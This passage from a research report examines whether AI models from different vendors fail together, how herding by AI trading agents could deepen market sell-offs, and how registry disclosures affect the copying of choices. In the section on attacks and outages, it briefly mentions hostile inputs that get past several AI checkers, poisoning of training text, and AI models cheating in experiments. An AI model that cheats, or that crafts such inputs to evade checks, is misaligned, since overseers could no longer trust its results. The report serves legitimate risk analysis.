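For firms, economists could repeat the European experiment with a narrower question. They could tell a random half of the firms which agent their domestic peers use most, then check a year later which agent each firm bought and whether it still uses it.

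## Whether choosing different vendors makes failures independent

Agents from different vendors may still fail together, because many of them run on language models trained on overlapping public text. If those models make the same mistakes, users of a dozen different agents would fail together anyway, so one agent's popularity may add little to the risk. People who worry about one dominant agent usually assume that its rivals would fail at other times and for other reasons.

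Flaws shared across vendors would change all three views of copying. An arbitrary winner would matter less if the losing products had the same flaw. Users who left a flawed agent for a rival would meet the flaw again, so self-correction would achieve little. The case for a common agent would get stronger. In the repair queue example, the common agent had to fail less than a tenth as often as its rivals. If half of the rivals' failures were also simultaneous, failing about 55% as often would be enough.

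### How often models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. It leaves out the rest because any two accurate models agree on most right answers.

The main data came from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would have matched a third of the time. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the models' differences from human ratings were also highly correlated.

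Models from the same developer matched more often, by 2.2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 6.6 on the second. On the second leaderboard, the only one where architecture was known, models with the same architecture matched 7.6 points more often. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched more often than two models of average accuracy, by about 13 points on the first leaderboard and about 5 on the second. The best models from different companies may therefore make more similar mistakes than weaker models do.

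One possible reason is that the few questions a strong model misses tend to have a very tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), which tested 12 models on common-sense problems, reports the opposite pattern. Weaker models overlapped most in what they failed, and Claude Opus 4.7 was least like the others. But the paper measured overlap as the number of problems both models failed divided by the number at least one failed, which rises with the failure rate even when failures are independent. Two models that fail independently would score 43% if each failed 60% of problems, and 11% if each failed 20%.

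Different vendor names can also hide similarities between models. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

But random choice is a low baseline, because wrong options are rarely equally tempting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because it looked attractive, and a human law student might well choose it too.

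Joint failures can be rare even when the match rate is high. If two models each miss 10% of questions independently, they both miss only 1%, even if they always choose the same wrong answer on those questions.

### Correlated forecasting errors

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to estimate the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Spiro concludes that consulting all three is only slightly more informative than consulting one.

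But both errors include the same outcome, which makes them correlated even if the forecasts have nothing in common. Suppose half of the events happen, and two programs each pick a random percentage between 0 and 100. The outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each forecast has a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between the errors is

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75.

The errors of two random number generators would be almost as correlated as those of the real models. The models forecast much better than random number generators, so the comparison doesn't prove that their errors were independent, but a correlation of 0.77 is weak evidence that they weren't. All three models also overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is stronger evidence that their errors were related.

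Spiro also looked for signs that human forecasters had picked up the models' errors after ChatGPT's launch and found none, but the test was too small to rule out a modest effect.

### Hard questions can look like shared defects

Models can also fail together simply because some questions are hard. Suppose two models err independently, with a 5% chance of failing each of 90 easy questions and an 80% chance of failing each of 10 hard ones. Each model gets 12.5% of the questions wrong on average. If those failures were spread evenly, both models would fail on 0.125², or 1.6%, of the questions. Instead, they both fail on

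(90 × 0.05² + 10 × 0.8²) / 100 = 6.6%.

The correlation between the two models' failures is 0.46, even though the models have no defect in common. For any given question, knowing that one model failed doesn't help predict whether the other did.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, applied this objection to the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. They estimated each model's ability and each question's difficulty, then checked whether models still agreed more than those estimates would predict. Much of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

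This correction can hide a defect that the models share, though. If every model mishandles leap years, the method rates questions about leap years as hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed unrelated, and their similarity showed up only after models from other companies were added. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough account of difficulty and ability can attribute any pattern of agreement to those two factors. They conclude that some of the similarity on the larger leaderboard is real, and what remained after the correction seemed to depend on who had built the models. They can't tell whether any of the similarity on the smaller leaderboard is real.

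In August 2026, the small publisher Future Shock released a broader study, *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026), which compared the results of 395 models on 27,842 questions. The median agreement between models was 0.498, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance from their individual failure rates. After Zinner adjusted for question difficulty, the median correlation was −0.018. These are different measures, so the drop isn't a strict before-and-after comparison, and only about 4% of the possible pairs of models had enough questions in common to be counted. Zinner then gave ten models 1,500 new questions and found that a small positive dependence of 0.068 remained between models from different families (lines of related models, usually from one developer).

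Some pairs of models share more mistakes than equally accurate pairs that answered the same questions, which difficulty alone can't easily explain. Tieman and Markou (2026) studied such differences among 38 models from 20 providers in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They collected the models' replies to 100 open-ended chat prompts and measured how similar the replies were by compressing them in pairs, since two texts compress better together when they follow similar patterns. Pairs of models with more similar replies tended to choose the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. The link was modest, with an average rank correlation of about 0.2 after controls for accuracy and similarity of meaning.

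Most joint failure on these benchmarks therefore probably comes from hard questions, and a smaller part from similarities between particular models.

### Vendor names are a weak guide

Two models from the same company usually share only slightly more errors than two from rival companies, which suggests that choosing different vendors does little to make models fail differently. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine families. On a mixture of easier benchmarks, the average correlation between errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.46 across families. On a harder benchmark, it was 0.40 within a family and 0.38 across families.

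Smaller studies found no advantage in using different vendors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that 15 small models tended to misjudge the same quantities in the same direction, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.69. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than the rest. Removing suspected mistakes from the answer key made little difference.

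Even when a different family does lower the correlation, joint failures may hardly fall. If two models fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and their failures have correlation r, then

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this formula to 15 open models from five families. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, choosing two models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

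A model from a different vendor can lose most of the benefit of less correlated failures if it is slightly less accurate. If two models from the same vendor each fail 20% of the time and their failures have a correlation of 0.36, they fail together 9.8% of the time. Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another vendor, with a correlation of 0.26, lowers that to 8.2%. But if the replacement fails 25% of the time, the figure rises to 9.5%.

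Combining programs written by different models reduces failures, but by less than it would if the programs failed independently. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 problems and combined the programs by majority vote. Groups of five raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if failures were independent. When one model wrote all the programs, the corresponding figure was less than 30%. Nogueira and colleagues also cite a well-known experiment by Knight and Leveson in which human programmers, working independently from the same specification, often wrote programs that failed on the same inputs.

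Partial independence can still be valuable. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment with coding agents in which a vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131.

Choosing different vendors doesn't help when every model fails on the same task. Chen found that 67 models from 21 providers all missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models imply a rate of about 2.3%. Seventeen problems is a small sample, but the gap suggests that pairwise correlations can understate the risk of all models failing at once.

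### Why the cause of joint failure matters

Joint failure harms adopters whether it comes from a shared defect or a hard task. If every model misreads a complicated new tax rule, thousands of firms could file wrong returns in the same month. In the example with easy and hard questions, if 1,000 firms all use one model and it gives them all the same answer, all 1,000 fail on 12.5% of questions. Splitting the firms evenly among ten models makes complete failure rare, but on average about 800 firms still fail on each hard question.

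Joint errors are also hard to notice because agents that share a blind spot can appear to confirm one another, as Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out. In the same example, when one model is wrong, a second opinion from the other is also wrong 53% of the time.

People who never chose an agent can be harmed too. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed how firms can hire worse staff by sharing one algorithm, and Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by firms that use different ones. Each of 20 firms picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so not all of the rejections were mistakes.

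The right remedy depends on the cause of the failures. If one vendor's model has a defect, switching to another vendor avoids it. If all vendors' models learned the same false claim from the same public text, adopters need a check that doesn't rely on such a model, such as a person or a fixed rule. If the models fail because the task is hard, adopters need a better model or a way to recognise hard cases. In the example, sending the ten hard questions to a reliable expert would reduce joint failures from 6.6% to 0.2% of questions without any change of vendor.

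Benchmarks may also exaggerate how often errors coincide in practice, because they test every model on the same questions. Real agents handle different tasks at different times, so their shared errors cause simultaneous losses only when something like a rule change gives many of them the same problem at once.

### Matching choices without copying

Agents can also make the same choice without seeing others' choices or making a factual error. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 301 people and 16 models to name things such as a city, a colour or a month. Some only had to give a valid answer, some were rewarded for matching an unseen partner, and some for differing from one. The table shows how often two answers matched.

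| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 8% |

When the aim was to differ, changing models cut unwanted matches from 27% to 8%, which was still twice the human rate. When nobody had asked the models to match or differ, as when an owner asks an agent to find any decent calendar skill, different models still agreed more than twice as often as people did.

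The models could produce plenty of alternative answers. When Ballestero and colleagues told them to list up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random, two copies of the same model gave the same answer only 12% of the time, and two different models did so 3% of the time. An instruction to randomise can therefore reduce matching answers more than a change of vendor can, at least when all the options are equally good.

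Agents competing for limited space do worse when they make the same choice. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini a daily choice between two identical roads. A road used by a share x of the drivers took 20 + 80x minutes, so an even split took everyone 60 minutes. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. The average rose to 95 minutes when the researchers added one sentence warning that many drivers would see the same message and switch to that road.

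About 96% of the agents stayed on the crowded road, apparently because they had all reasoned that the others would switch. With 47 drivers on that road and three on the other, moving to the emptier road would have cut a driver's trip from 95 minutes to 26. Yet the pattern lasted for all 100 rounds of the longest runs.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also shifted away from the emptier road after the warning, but they didn't settle permanently on one road, and their trips got only 3 to 5 minutes longer. Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before choosing kept its average trip between 70 and 75 minutes. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, with its default amount of reasoning, crowded onto one road even without the warning. Groups of 20 people averaged about 62 minutes, even with the warning. Some people habitually followed the message and others habitually did the opposite, which may have kept the roads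 balanced.

Ezaki and colleagues didn't test groups that mixed different models. After the warning, about 4% of the GPT agents and 13% of the Claude and Gemini agents chose the emptier road. If those rates held in an equal mixture of the three, about 10% of drivers would take that road, and travel time would average at least 86 minutes. Using three vendors would then be little better than using one, because most agents from each would choose the more crowded road.

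Giving agents different information worked better. In groups of 20 GPT agents, trips averaged 95 minutes when everyone got the warning and 71 when everyone got only the previous day's travel times. When five agents got the warning and the other 15 got the travel times, the average fell to 65.

### Attacks and outages

Benchmark errors are a poor guide to shared security weaknesses. An attacker needs only one input that works on many models, even if those models fail on different ordinary questions. Zinner found that severe conflicts between instructions made joint failures about 4.3 times as common. This shows that a single kind of hostile input can affect several models at once, but not how often this happens in real deployments. Milder shared errors in the evidence given to current models had no clear effect.

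*Builder, Defender, Breaker* warns that inputs designed to get past one AI checker often work on others, and that poisoned public text can reach every vendor that trains on it. But models can react very differently to the same bad influence, as the OpenAI and Claude models did in Vaid's cheating experiments.

Some attacks, such as the theft of Drift's access tokens, don't involve the model at all, so changing the model wouldn't stop them.

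Outages depend on infrastructure such as data centres, networks and software updates. Computers that didn't run Windows kept working during the CrowdStrike outage. Similarly, a second AI vendor could keep a firm running when the first goes down, even if their models make all the same mistakes. But if both vendors rent servers in the same data centre, one power failure could stop them both, no matter how different their models' mistakes are.

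## How matching decisions by AI agents could strain financial markets

Many agents in financial markets constantly face the same problem at once, because every investor sees the same prices. Markets are also a good place to test the argument's last claim, that simultaneous losses are worse than the same number of losses spread over time. Each sale lowers the price for everyone else who owns the asset, so one agent's decision to sell can force another to sell.

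### How one sale leads to another

A sell-off among AI agents could build up in four steps:

1. Many agents hold similar investments.
2. One signal, such as an alarming news report, makes them sell at the same time.
3. Sellers outnumber buyers, and prices fall.
4. The fall pushes other portfolios past their risk limits, so the agents managing them sell too, and prices fall further.

The second step doesn't require copying, which Hansen and Lee's trading agents almost never did. Song's *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* tested whether reading the same documents is enough, using agents that traded cryptocurrency and could not communicate. The average correlation between two agents' actions rose from 0.04 when they shared no documents to 0.41 when they shared all of them. Sharing documents did not reliably improve the agents' average profits.

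The average action of N agents whose actions have an average correlation of r varies about as much as that of N / [1 + (N − 1)r] independent agents. So 1,000 agents act like about 24 independent traders at a correlation of 0.04, but like only two or three at 0.41. But Song's agents traded against recorded prices, so their sales could not move the market.

In a live market, identical orders move prices because they don't cancel out. If 10,000 agents each buy or sell one share at random, the typical imbalance is about 100 shares, compared with 10,000 if they all sell. Price changes tend to grow with roughly the square root of an order's size, so this 100-fold larger imbalance would move the price about ten times as far.

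The fourth step can follow from a rule that is sensible for each investor. Suppose an investor with $100 never wants to have less than $80, and keeps three times the $20 cushion, or $60, in shares. If shares fall by 10%, the investor's wealth drops to $94 and the cushion to $14, so the rule allows only $42 in shares. The investor's shares are now worth $54, so the investor has to sell $12 worth just after a fall. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, notes that investors had $60–90 billion managed under such formulas in October 1987, when the stock market crashed.

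If each 1% fall triggers enough forced selling to lower prices by another k%, and that fall triggers more selling, the total fall is

1 / (1 − k)

times the original one. At k = 0.2 the total is 1.25 times the original, at 0.5 it is twice, and at 0.8 it is five times. At k = 1, the spiral has no limit. Kohli calls this the synchronised-liquidation multiplier and calculates k as the product of four things: the agents' share of the market, the fraction of their money under such a rule, how much the rule makes them sell, and how far a sale moves the price.

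For example, suppose agents manage 5% of the market and half of that money follows the rule above. A 1% fall in prices then makes them sell shares worth 0.03% of the market. If those sales lower prices by another 0.15%, k is 0.15 and the total fall is about 18% larger than the original fall. The spiral would continue without limit only if agents managed a third of the market.

### A simulation of AI-managed savings

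Kohli built a simulated market to estimate how large these effects might be when AI agents manage household wealth. It contains 20 large American stocks, with returns based on real data from 1990 to 2022, and about 3,000 agents. Each agent forms an opinion of the stocks, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk and trades. The agents follow fixed rules and don't use a language model, but Kohli based the similarity of their opinions on measurements of real language models.

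Half of the agents reduce their investments when the market becomes too volatile. Separately, 30% of the agents halve their investments after losing 15%. In the baseline, agents manage 5% of the market, and about 80% of them use the same AI provider, matching the leading chatbot's share of worldwide use in September 2026.

In the main result, the agents' own trading pushed the market down in a bad five-day period by 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%. A period counts as bad here if only 1% of periods are worse. These figures are rough, since another set of baseline runs gave 1.95% instead of 1.41%.

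Increasing the money under AI management fifteenfold therefore made the fall only about 3.5 times as large. The spiral of forced sales also added little. Even in a harsher version, where every agent had a risk rule and price changes were proportional to sales, the estimated k reached only 0.06, which would make a fall about 6% larger.

Comparing AI agents with an older kind of automated adviser better tests whether acting together makes losses worse. Kohli gave both kinds the same opinions, but the older adviser reviewed each client once a month, with different clients reviewed on different days. The AI agents checked risk daily and traded immediately, and they caused falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large. Some of this difference may be because the older adviser traded less overall, and the estimated ratio at the baseline share was imprecise (1.82, plus or minus 0.79).

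Much of the harm falls on people who don't use an agent. If agents own 5% of the market and push prices down by 1.4%, other investors bear about 95% of the paper loss. Prices recover as new buyers arrive, but anyone who has to sell before then takes a real loss.

Agents made fast crashes much worse. When Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with agents managing 10% of the market, they added 8.6 percentage points to a fall of 39.7%. They made the long decline of 2008 slightly shallower because they sold early and started buying back before the bottom. The spiral of selling can also become dangerous if ordinary buyers disappear. When Kohli let market stress as much as triple the effect of each sale on prices, one of three simulated markets collapsed.

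### Why one dominant model did not deepen market-wide falls

When about 80% of clients use one provider, the agents' opinions vary about as much as those of two independent investors, however many clients there are. Spreading the clients over a huge number of providers would raise the equivalent number of independent investors to only 3.5, because Kohli assumes that nearly half of the variation in models' opinions is common to all models.

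Yet market-wide falls were no larger when one provider dominated. Among agents that acted on strong opinions, the bad five-day fall was 1.44% with a single provider and 2.05% with fully independent opinions. Kohli attributes this to opinions mostly moving money between stocks. An agent with a favorable opinion of one company buys its shares and sells others, so the agent's total investment hardly changes. The whole market falls when risk rules make agents cut their total investment, and those rules respond to the same market volatility whichever model the agents use.

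This depends heavily on how Kohli designed the agents. The AI model picks stocks, while separate rules determine when the agent leaves the market. A real agent might read the news and decide to sell everything, in which case a dominant model could directly cause a market-wide fall.

Kohli came closer to this case by giving agents falsely pessimistic information for five days. The market fell by 1.05% when the information reached only the provider with 80% of clients, and by 0.19% when it reached only one of ten equal providers. When it reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2% or 1.3%, whether or not clients were divided among ten providers.

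Kohli also concludes that concentration causes crowding, where many clients buy or sell the same few stocks, but the direct evidence for this is weak. Dividing clients among ten equal providers reduced the agents' effect on individual stocks, relative to the market, by only about 1% in the baseline and 5% among agents with strong opinions. Tailoring opinions more closely to each client reduced it by 10% and 15%, respectively.

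### What reduced the falls in the simulation

Kohli tested several remedies against the baseline. The margins in the table are 95% intervals.

| Change | Effect on the bad five-day fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers | No change (±5%) |
| Opinions tailored much more to each client | 6% larger (±3%) |
| Large random variation added to opinions | 12% larger (±4%) |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller (±6%) |
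| A cap on agents' daily trading | 35% smaller (±4%) |
| Different risk-rule settings for different clients | 52% smaller (±6%) |
| The last three together | 63% smaller (±4%) |

Random variation made agents trade so much that it cost clients the equivalent of about 2.3% a year. The successful remedies changed how and when agents traded. With different risk settings, for example, one client's agent starts selling at a lower level of volatility than another's. The cap on agents' trading applies only once they account for a fifth of normal trading volume, and then limits them to a tenth.

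The best remedy depends on the rule that triggers the selling. When every agent sold in response to volatility, varying the settings reduced the fall by 65%, while slowing trading reduced it by 19%. When every agent sold in response to its own losses, slowing trading reduced the fall by 34%, but varying the settings had no clear effect. Clients already had different portfolios, so they reached their loss limits at different times even with the same settings.

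The combined remedy had no measurable cost to clients, though under other assumptions estimates ranged from a loss of about 1% a year to a gain of 2.7%. The simulation applies the remedy to every agent at once, but a platform that slowed its trades while its rivals did not could leave its clients selling last, at the lowest prices. Kohli's simulation also leaves out investors who buy because agents have pushed prices too low, or who sell first because they expect the agents to sell.

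### How one type of algorithm could take over

Kohli chose the share of money that agents manage. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) models how AI's share of the market could grow by itself.

In their model, each fund manager who adopts AI makes it more attractive to the next. AI forecasts look more accurate because many investors trade on them and push prices in the predicted direction. Managers who reject the common approach and then do badly also risk losing their jobs, and van de Rijt expects lock-in under this kind of penalty. If this pressure is strong enough, adoption jumps to a state where one type of algorithm dominates. Managers' own skills fade in the meantime, so returning to human judgement takes longer than the switch to AI did.

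Even the model does not always produce this outcome. In a simulation that began with 10% of investors using AI, adoption levelled off at about 40%.

Meng and Chen estimate the effect on extreme losses with a multiplier of the same form as Kohli's, 1 / (1 − r), where

r = φρβ / λ′.

Here φ is the share of investors using AI (0.70 in their estimate), ρ is the similarity of those investors' signals (0.60), and β is how strongly a change in price affects the real value of the asset (0.28), for instance by making it harder for a company to borrow. The last term, λ′, is how far a trade moves the price. They estimate that r is between 0.15 and 0.35, which makes extreme losses 18–54% larger.

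The formula has a serious problem because λ′ is in the denominator, which makes losses larger when trades move prices less. Meng and Chen describe a fall in λ′ as a loss of market depth, but by their own definition it is a gain in depth, since trades move prices less in a deeper market. In Kohli's multiplier, a larger price effect makes the spiral stronger, as one would expect from forced selling. The 18–54% range is therefore better treated as an illustration than as a forecast.

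### What the 13F filings can support

Meng and Chen compare their model with 13F filings, the quarterly reports in which large investment managers list their American shareholdings. The data cover 99.5 million holdings and 10,957 managers from 2013 to 2024, but the main comparison stops at the end of 2022.

Portfolios became more alike. On a scale where 0 means no shared holdings and 1 means identical proportions, average similarity rose from 0.089 before late 2016 to 0.100 afterwards. It reached 0.131 in mid-2020, during the pandemic. The overlap between managers' ten largest holdings rose from 38% to 52%.

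But these changes came before today's AI agents. The "post-AI" period begins with the first wave of deep learning in asset management and ends within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. Portfolios can also converge without AI. If a few technology companies grow faster than the rest of the market, the portfolios that hold them become more alike even if nobody trades.

Meng and Chen try to isolate AI's effect by predicting which managers would be most receptive to it. Their main predictor combines a manager's early holdings of the 50 most widely owned stocks with the growing similarity of other managers' portfolios. A general move into large companies could affect both. They control for index funds and very large companies, and call the causal evidence only suggestive.

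A more useful test is to measure how far apart investors' returns spread under stress. Among managers who mentioned AI in their filings, the spread was about the same in stressful and calm quarters. Among those who did not, it was 41% larger in stressful quarters. This fits the idea that AI users make the same mistakes in both calm and stressful periods, but the data are quarterly and include few crises.

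The filings are therefore evidence that portfolios gradually became more similar. They cannot show whether agents sold within minutes of each other or whether those sales forced others to sell.

### Why the two models disagree about diversity

In Meng and Chen's model, making AI systems less alike reduces the risk. Lowering ρ from 0.7 to 0.3 reduces their multiplier from 1.52 to 1.08. In Kohli's model, however, more diverse opinions don't reduce market-wide falls.

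The number of assets probably explains much of the disagreement. Meng and Chen's market has only one risky asset, so an investor who becomes pessimistic has to leave the market, while Kohli's investors can move to another of the 20 stocks. Diversity among models would therefore help more if agents' opinions mainly determine how much to invest than if they mainly determine which stocks to buy.

The models also differ on whether slowing trades helps. In Kohli's simulation, spreading every agent's trades over several days helped. Meng and Chen found that limits on trading speed made extreme losses worse, because fast AI traders withdrew and slower ones could not replace them. A rule might work if it slowed large sales without slowing the traders who would buy from the sellers, but neither model tests this directly.

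### What central banks have said

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole British financial system, published a report on AI in April 2025. Kohli lists the report among official warnings that herding and concentration could threaten stability. In December, ESRB (2025), the European Union body that monitors system-wide financial risk, warned that similar models could lead to matching investments and larger market reactions. It ranked this concern below the difficulty of monitoring AI and dependence on a few providers.

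In its *Annual Economic Report 2026*, released in June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, called for more visibility into how investors use AI, so that supervisors can detect herding and matching exposures that result from AI models. But its overview, *From resilience to robustness?* (2026), gave more attention to the danger that the boom in AI investment could end abruptly. The overview also warned that heavily indebted hedge funds could be forced into a spiral of government bond sales, which could happen without AI agents.

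Two days later, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, discussed agents more directly in her speech *Agents of change* (2026). She said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. If agents responded similarly to the same triggers, they could make a stressed market more volatile.

Breeden also suggested further work on whether markets need a way to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. American exchanges already pause trading when the market falls by 7% in a day. The falls of 1% to 2% that agents typically caused in Kohli's bad periods would not trigger such a pause by themselves, but they could add to a larger crash.

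The Bank of England told Parliament in April that it was studying herding that could worsen sell-offs, and it rejected a committee's description of its approach as "wait-and-see", according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). One of its tests, BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), is a joint simulation with the German central bank that compares portfolio managers based on language models with others that follow fixed rules. This could test Kohli's assumption that agents leave the market together because of risk rules rather than the models themselves.

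### Which data would show the effect in real markets

Neither Kohli nor Meng and Chen report a real sell-off caused by AI agents. The clearest observed cases are older. Formula-driven selling contributed to the 1987 crash, and in August 2007 funds that used similar mathematical strategies sold similar holdings at the same time. These events show that matching rules can produce forced sales, but they don't show how AI agents would behave.

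Meng and Chen mention a more recent case, the 12.4% fall in Japan's Nikkei index on one day in August 2024. That fall happened, but their figure of an 8.5% drop within 15 minutes comes from their model.

To detect the effect, supervisors would need to know when agents trade, what they buy or sell, which model they use and whether a risk rule triggered the order. Kohli proposes that platforms report only their combined trades, with a little random noise to protect clients. Supervisors could combine these totals with market volatility and an estimate of how far trades move prices to form an index. In 240 simulated markets, such an index explained about 56% of the later variation in bad five-day falls, while the concentration of AI providers explained none.

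The agents' combined trades alone would not show whether the agents caused a fall in price or just reacted to the same bad news as everyone else. One clue would be whether the price partly recovers once the selling stops, which it should do if forced selling caused the fall but not if lasting bad news did.

Outages at AI providers could give stronger evidence. If a large provider failed for a few hours during a sell-off, researchers could compare stocks widely held by its clients' agents with similar stocks that those agents rarely held. If the widely held stocks saw less selling and fell less during the outage, that would suggest the agents had been pushing prices down.

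Platforms could test the risk rules more directly by randomly giving some clients identical limits and others slightly different ones, all within the range that suits each client. If orders bunched together among clients with identical limits but spread out among the rest, the shared limits would be causing the simultaneous sales. Testing whether spreading out the orders also made prices fall less would require a large enough platform, or several running the test together.

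## Which disclosures would weaken blind copying

A financial supervisor may be able to order a platform to hand over its data, but most people who install a skill have only what the registry shows them. That information can mislead them in several ways, and each needs a different kind of disclosure.

| Mistake | What could correct it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming the most popular skill is the best | A different ranking, or hidden counts | Randomised experiments with news stories and songs |
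| Assuming the popularity is real | Verified counts and publishers | It blocks known tricks, but its effect on choices is untested |
| Assuming many users means many tests | Test results, including failures, and removals | Cascade models and one experiment with AI agents |
| Assuming different products fail separately | Lists of models, skills and suppliers | Proposals and incomplete lists |

### Ranking by quality

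In *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2017) tested whether a website could show popularity and still have the better items become the most popular. They recruited 1,621 unpaid volunteers through Google adverts and showed them ten popular-science stories. Each person opened one story, then chose whether to recommend it. The researchers measured a story's quality by the share of its readers who recommended it.

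Researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four displays and ran each display in four separate worlds of about 100 people. Two of the displays had bars showing how many recommendations each story had received in the participant's own world.

| Order of stories | Popularity bars | Top story's average share | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most recommended first | Yes | 50% | 0.57 |
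| Highest quality first | Yes | 35% | 0.52 |
| Highest quality first | No | 27% | 0.45 |
| Random | No | 19% | 0.35 |

When the most recommended stories came first, each world had a different winner, and in two worlds the winner was a low-quality story. When the best stories came first and the bars were visible, the winner was always one of the same two good stories. Outcomes also differed significantly less from world to world.

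Part of that consistency comes from the study's design. Abeliuk and colleagues calculated quality from all 16 worlds together, so every quality-ranked world had the same order at any moment. Any shared order, even an arbitrary one, would have made the winners more alike.

A real registry has only one history. In a single world, each story had about ten readers on average. If 45% of people would recommend a story, an estimate from ten readers has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, which is about as large as the full range of the stories' overall rates, roughly 35% to 50%. Ranking by quality would therefore work poorly for new skills, which have few users to judge them.

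### When counts help the better product

A model that Krumme and colleagues fitted to Music Lab shows why the order matters so much. The chance that someone tries product i is proportional to

v_i(a_i + d_i),

where v_i is the visibility of its place in the list, a_i is the appeal of its name and d_i is its number of downloads. Someone who tries it then downloads it with probability q_i, which is its quality.

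Suppose skill A has 20 downloads and skill B has 10, but 50% of the people who try B download it, compared with 40% for A. The top place is twice as visible as the second, and neither name has any appeal, so a_i is zero for both. If the registry puts the most downloaded skill first, 80% of people try A, and it gets 76% of new downloads. Its current share is 67%, so the worse skill's lead grows.

If the registry puts B, the better skill, first, half of people try A and half try B, and A gets only 44% of new downloads. B eventually overtakes A, and from then on the download counts also help B. Social influence therefore helps a good product when the ranking gives it enough visibility to outweigh a rival's head start. Earlier theoretical work cited by Abeliuk and colleagues proves that, under some rankings of this kind, the best product almost surely ends up with the whole market.

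That result is good for news stories, but with AI agents it could produce a monoculture. The result also depends on users being able to judge quality. A calendar skill that books meetings well while secretly copying passwords would rise to the top of the ranking, so a registry would need to check for hidden flaws before user satisfaction affected the ranking.

### Hiding counts and shuffling the list

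Removing the bars from the quality-ranked list cut the top story's share from 35% to 27%. But position mattered even without them. In the randomly ordered list, the top story got about 30% of clicks, three times what it would have got if people had ignored position. Once people had opened a story, neither its position nor the bars detectably affected whether they recommended it.

In the later song-buying experiment by Antenore and colleagues, position affected market shares but download counts did not, which also suggests that changing the order would do more than hiding the counts. The first slot on the page got up to 5% more downloads than other slots, even though the site placed the songs at random. In the scrolling list, the top two songs took 45% of all downloads. These were already the two most popular songs, so their position explains only part of that share.

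However, the counts in that experiment came from a control group that had chosen without seeing any counts. They were a reliable guide to what people liked, and new purchases didn't change them. The experiment therefore can't show that a live counter is harmless when early luck or an attacker has inflated it.

A registry could shuffle the skills that match a search about equally well, though shuffling all 68,000 wouldn't be useful. This might matter most for AI agents. The small OpenAI models that Haochuan Wang tested strongly preferred the first of two identical tools, so shuffling would spread their choices even if it didn't make any choice better. A registry could also put the most recently recommended items first. Abeliuk and colleagues cite an experiment by Lerman and Hogg in which this order made popularity more equal and more predictable. However, an attacker could exploit it by sending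 a steady trickle of fake recommendations.

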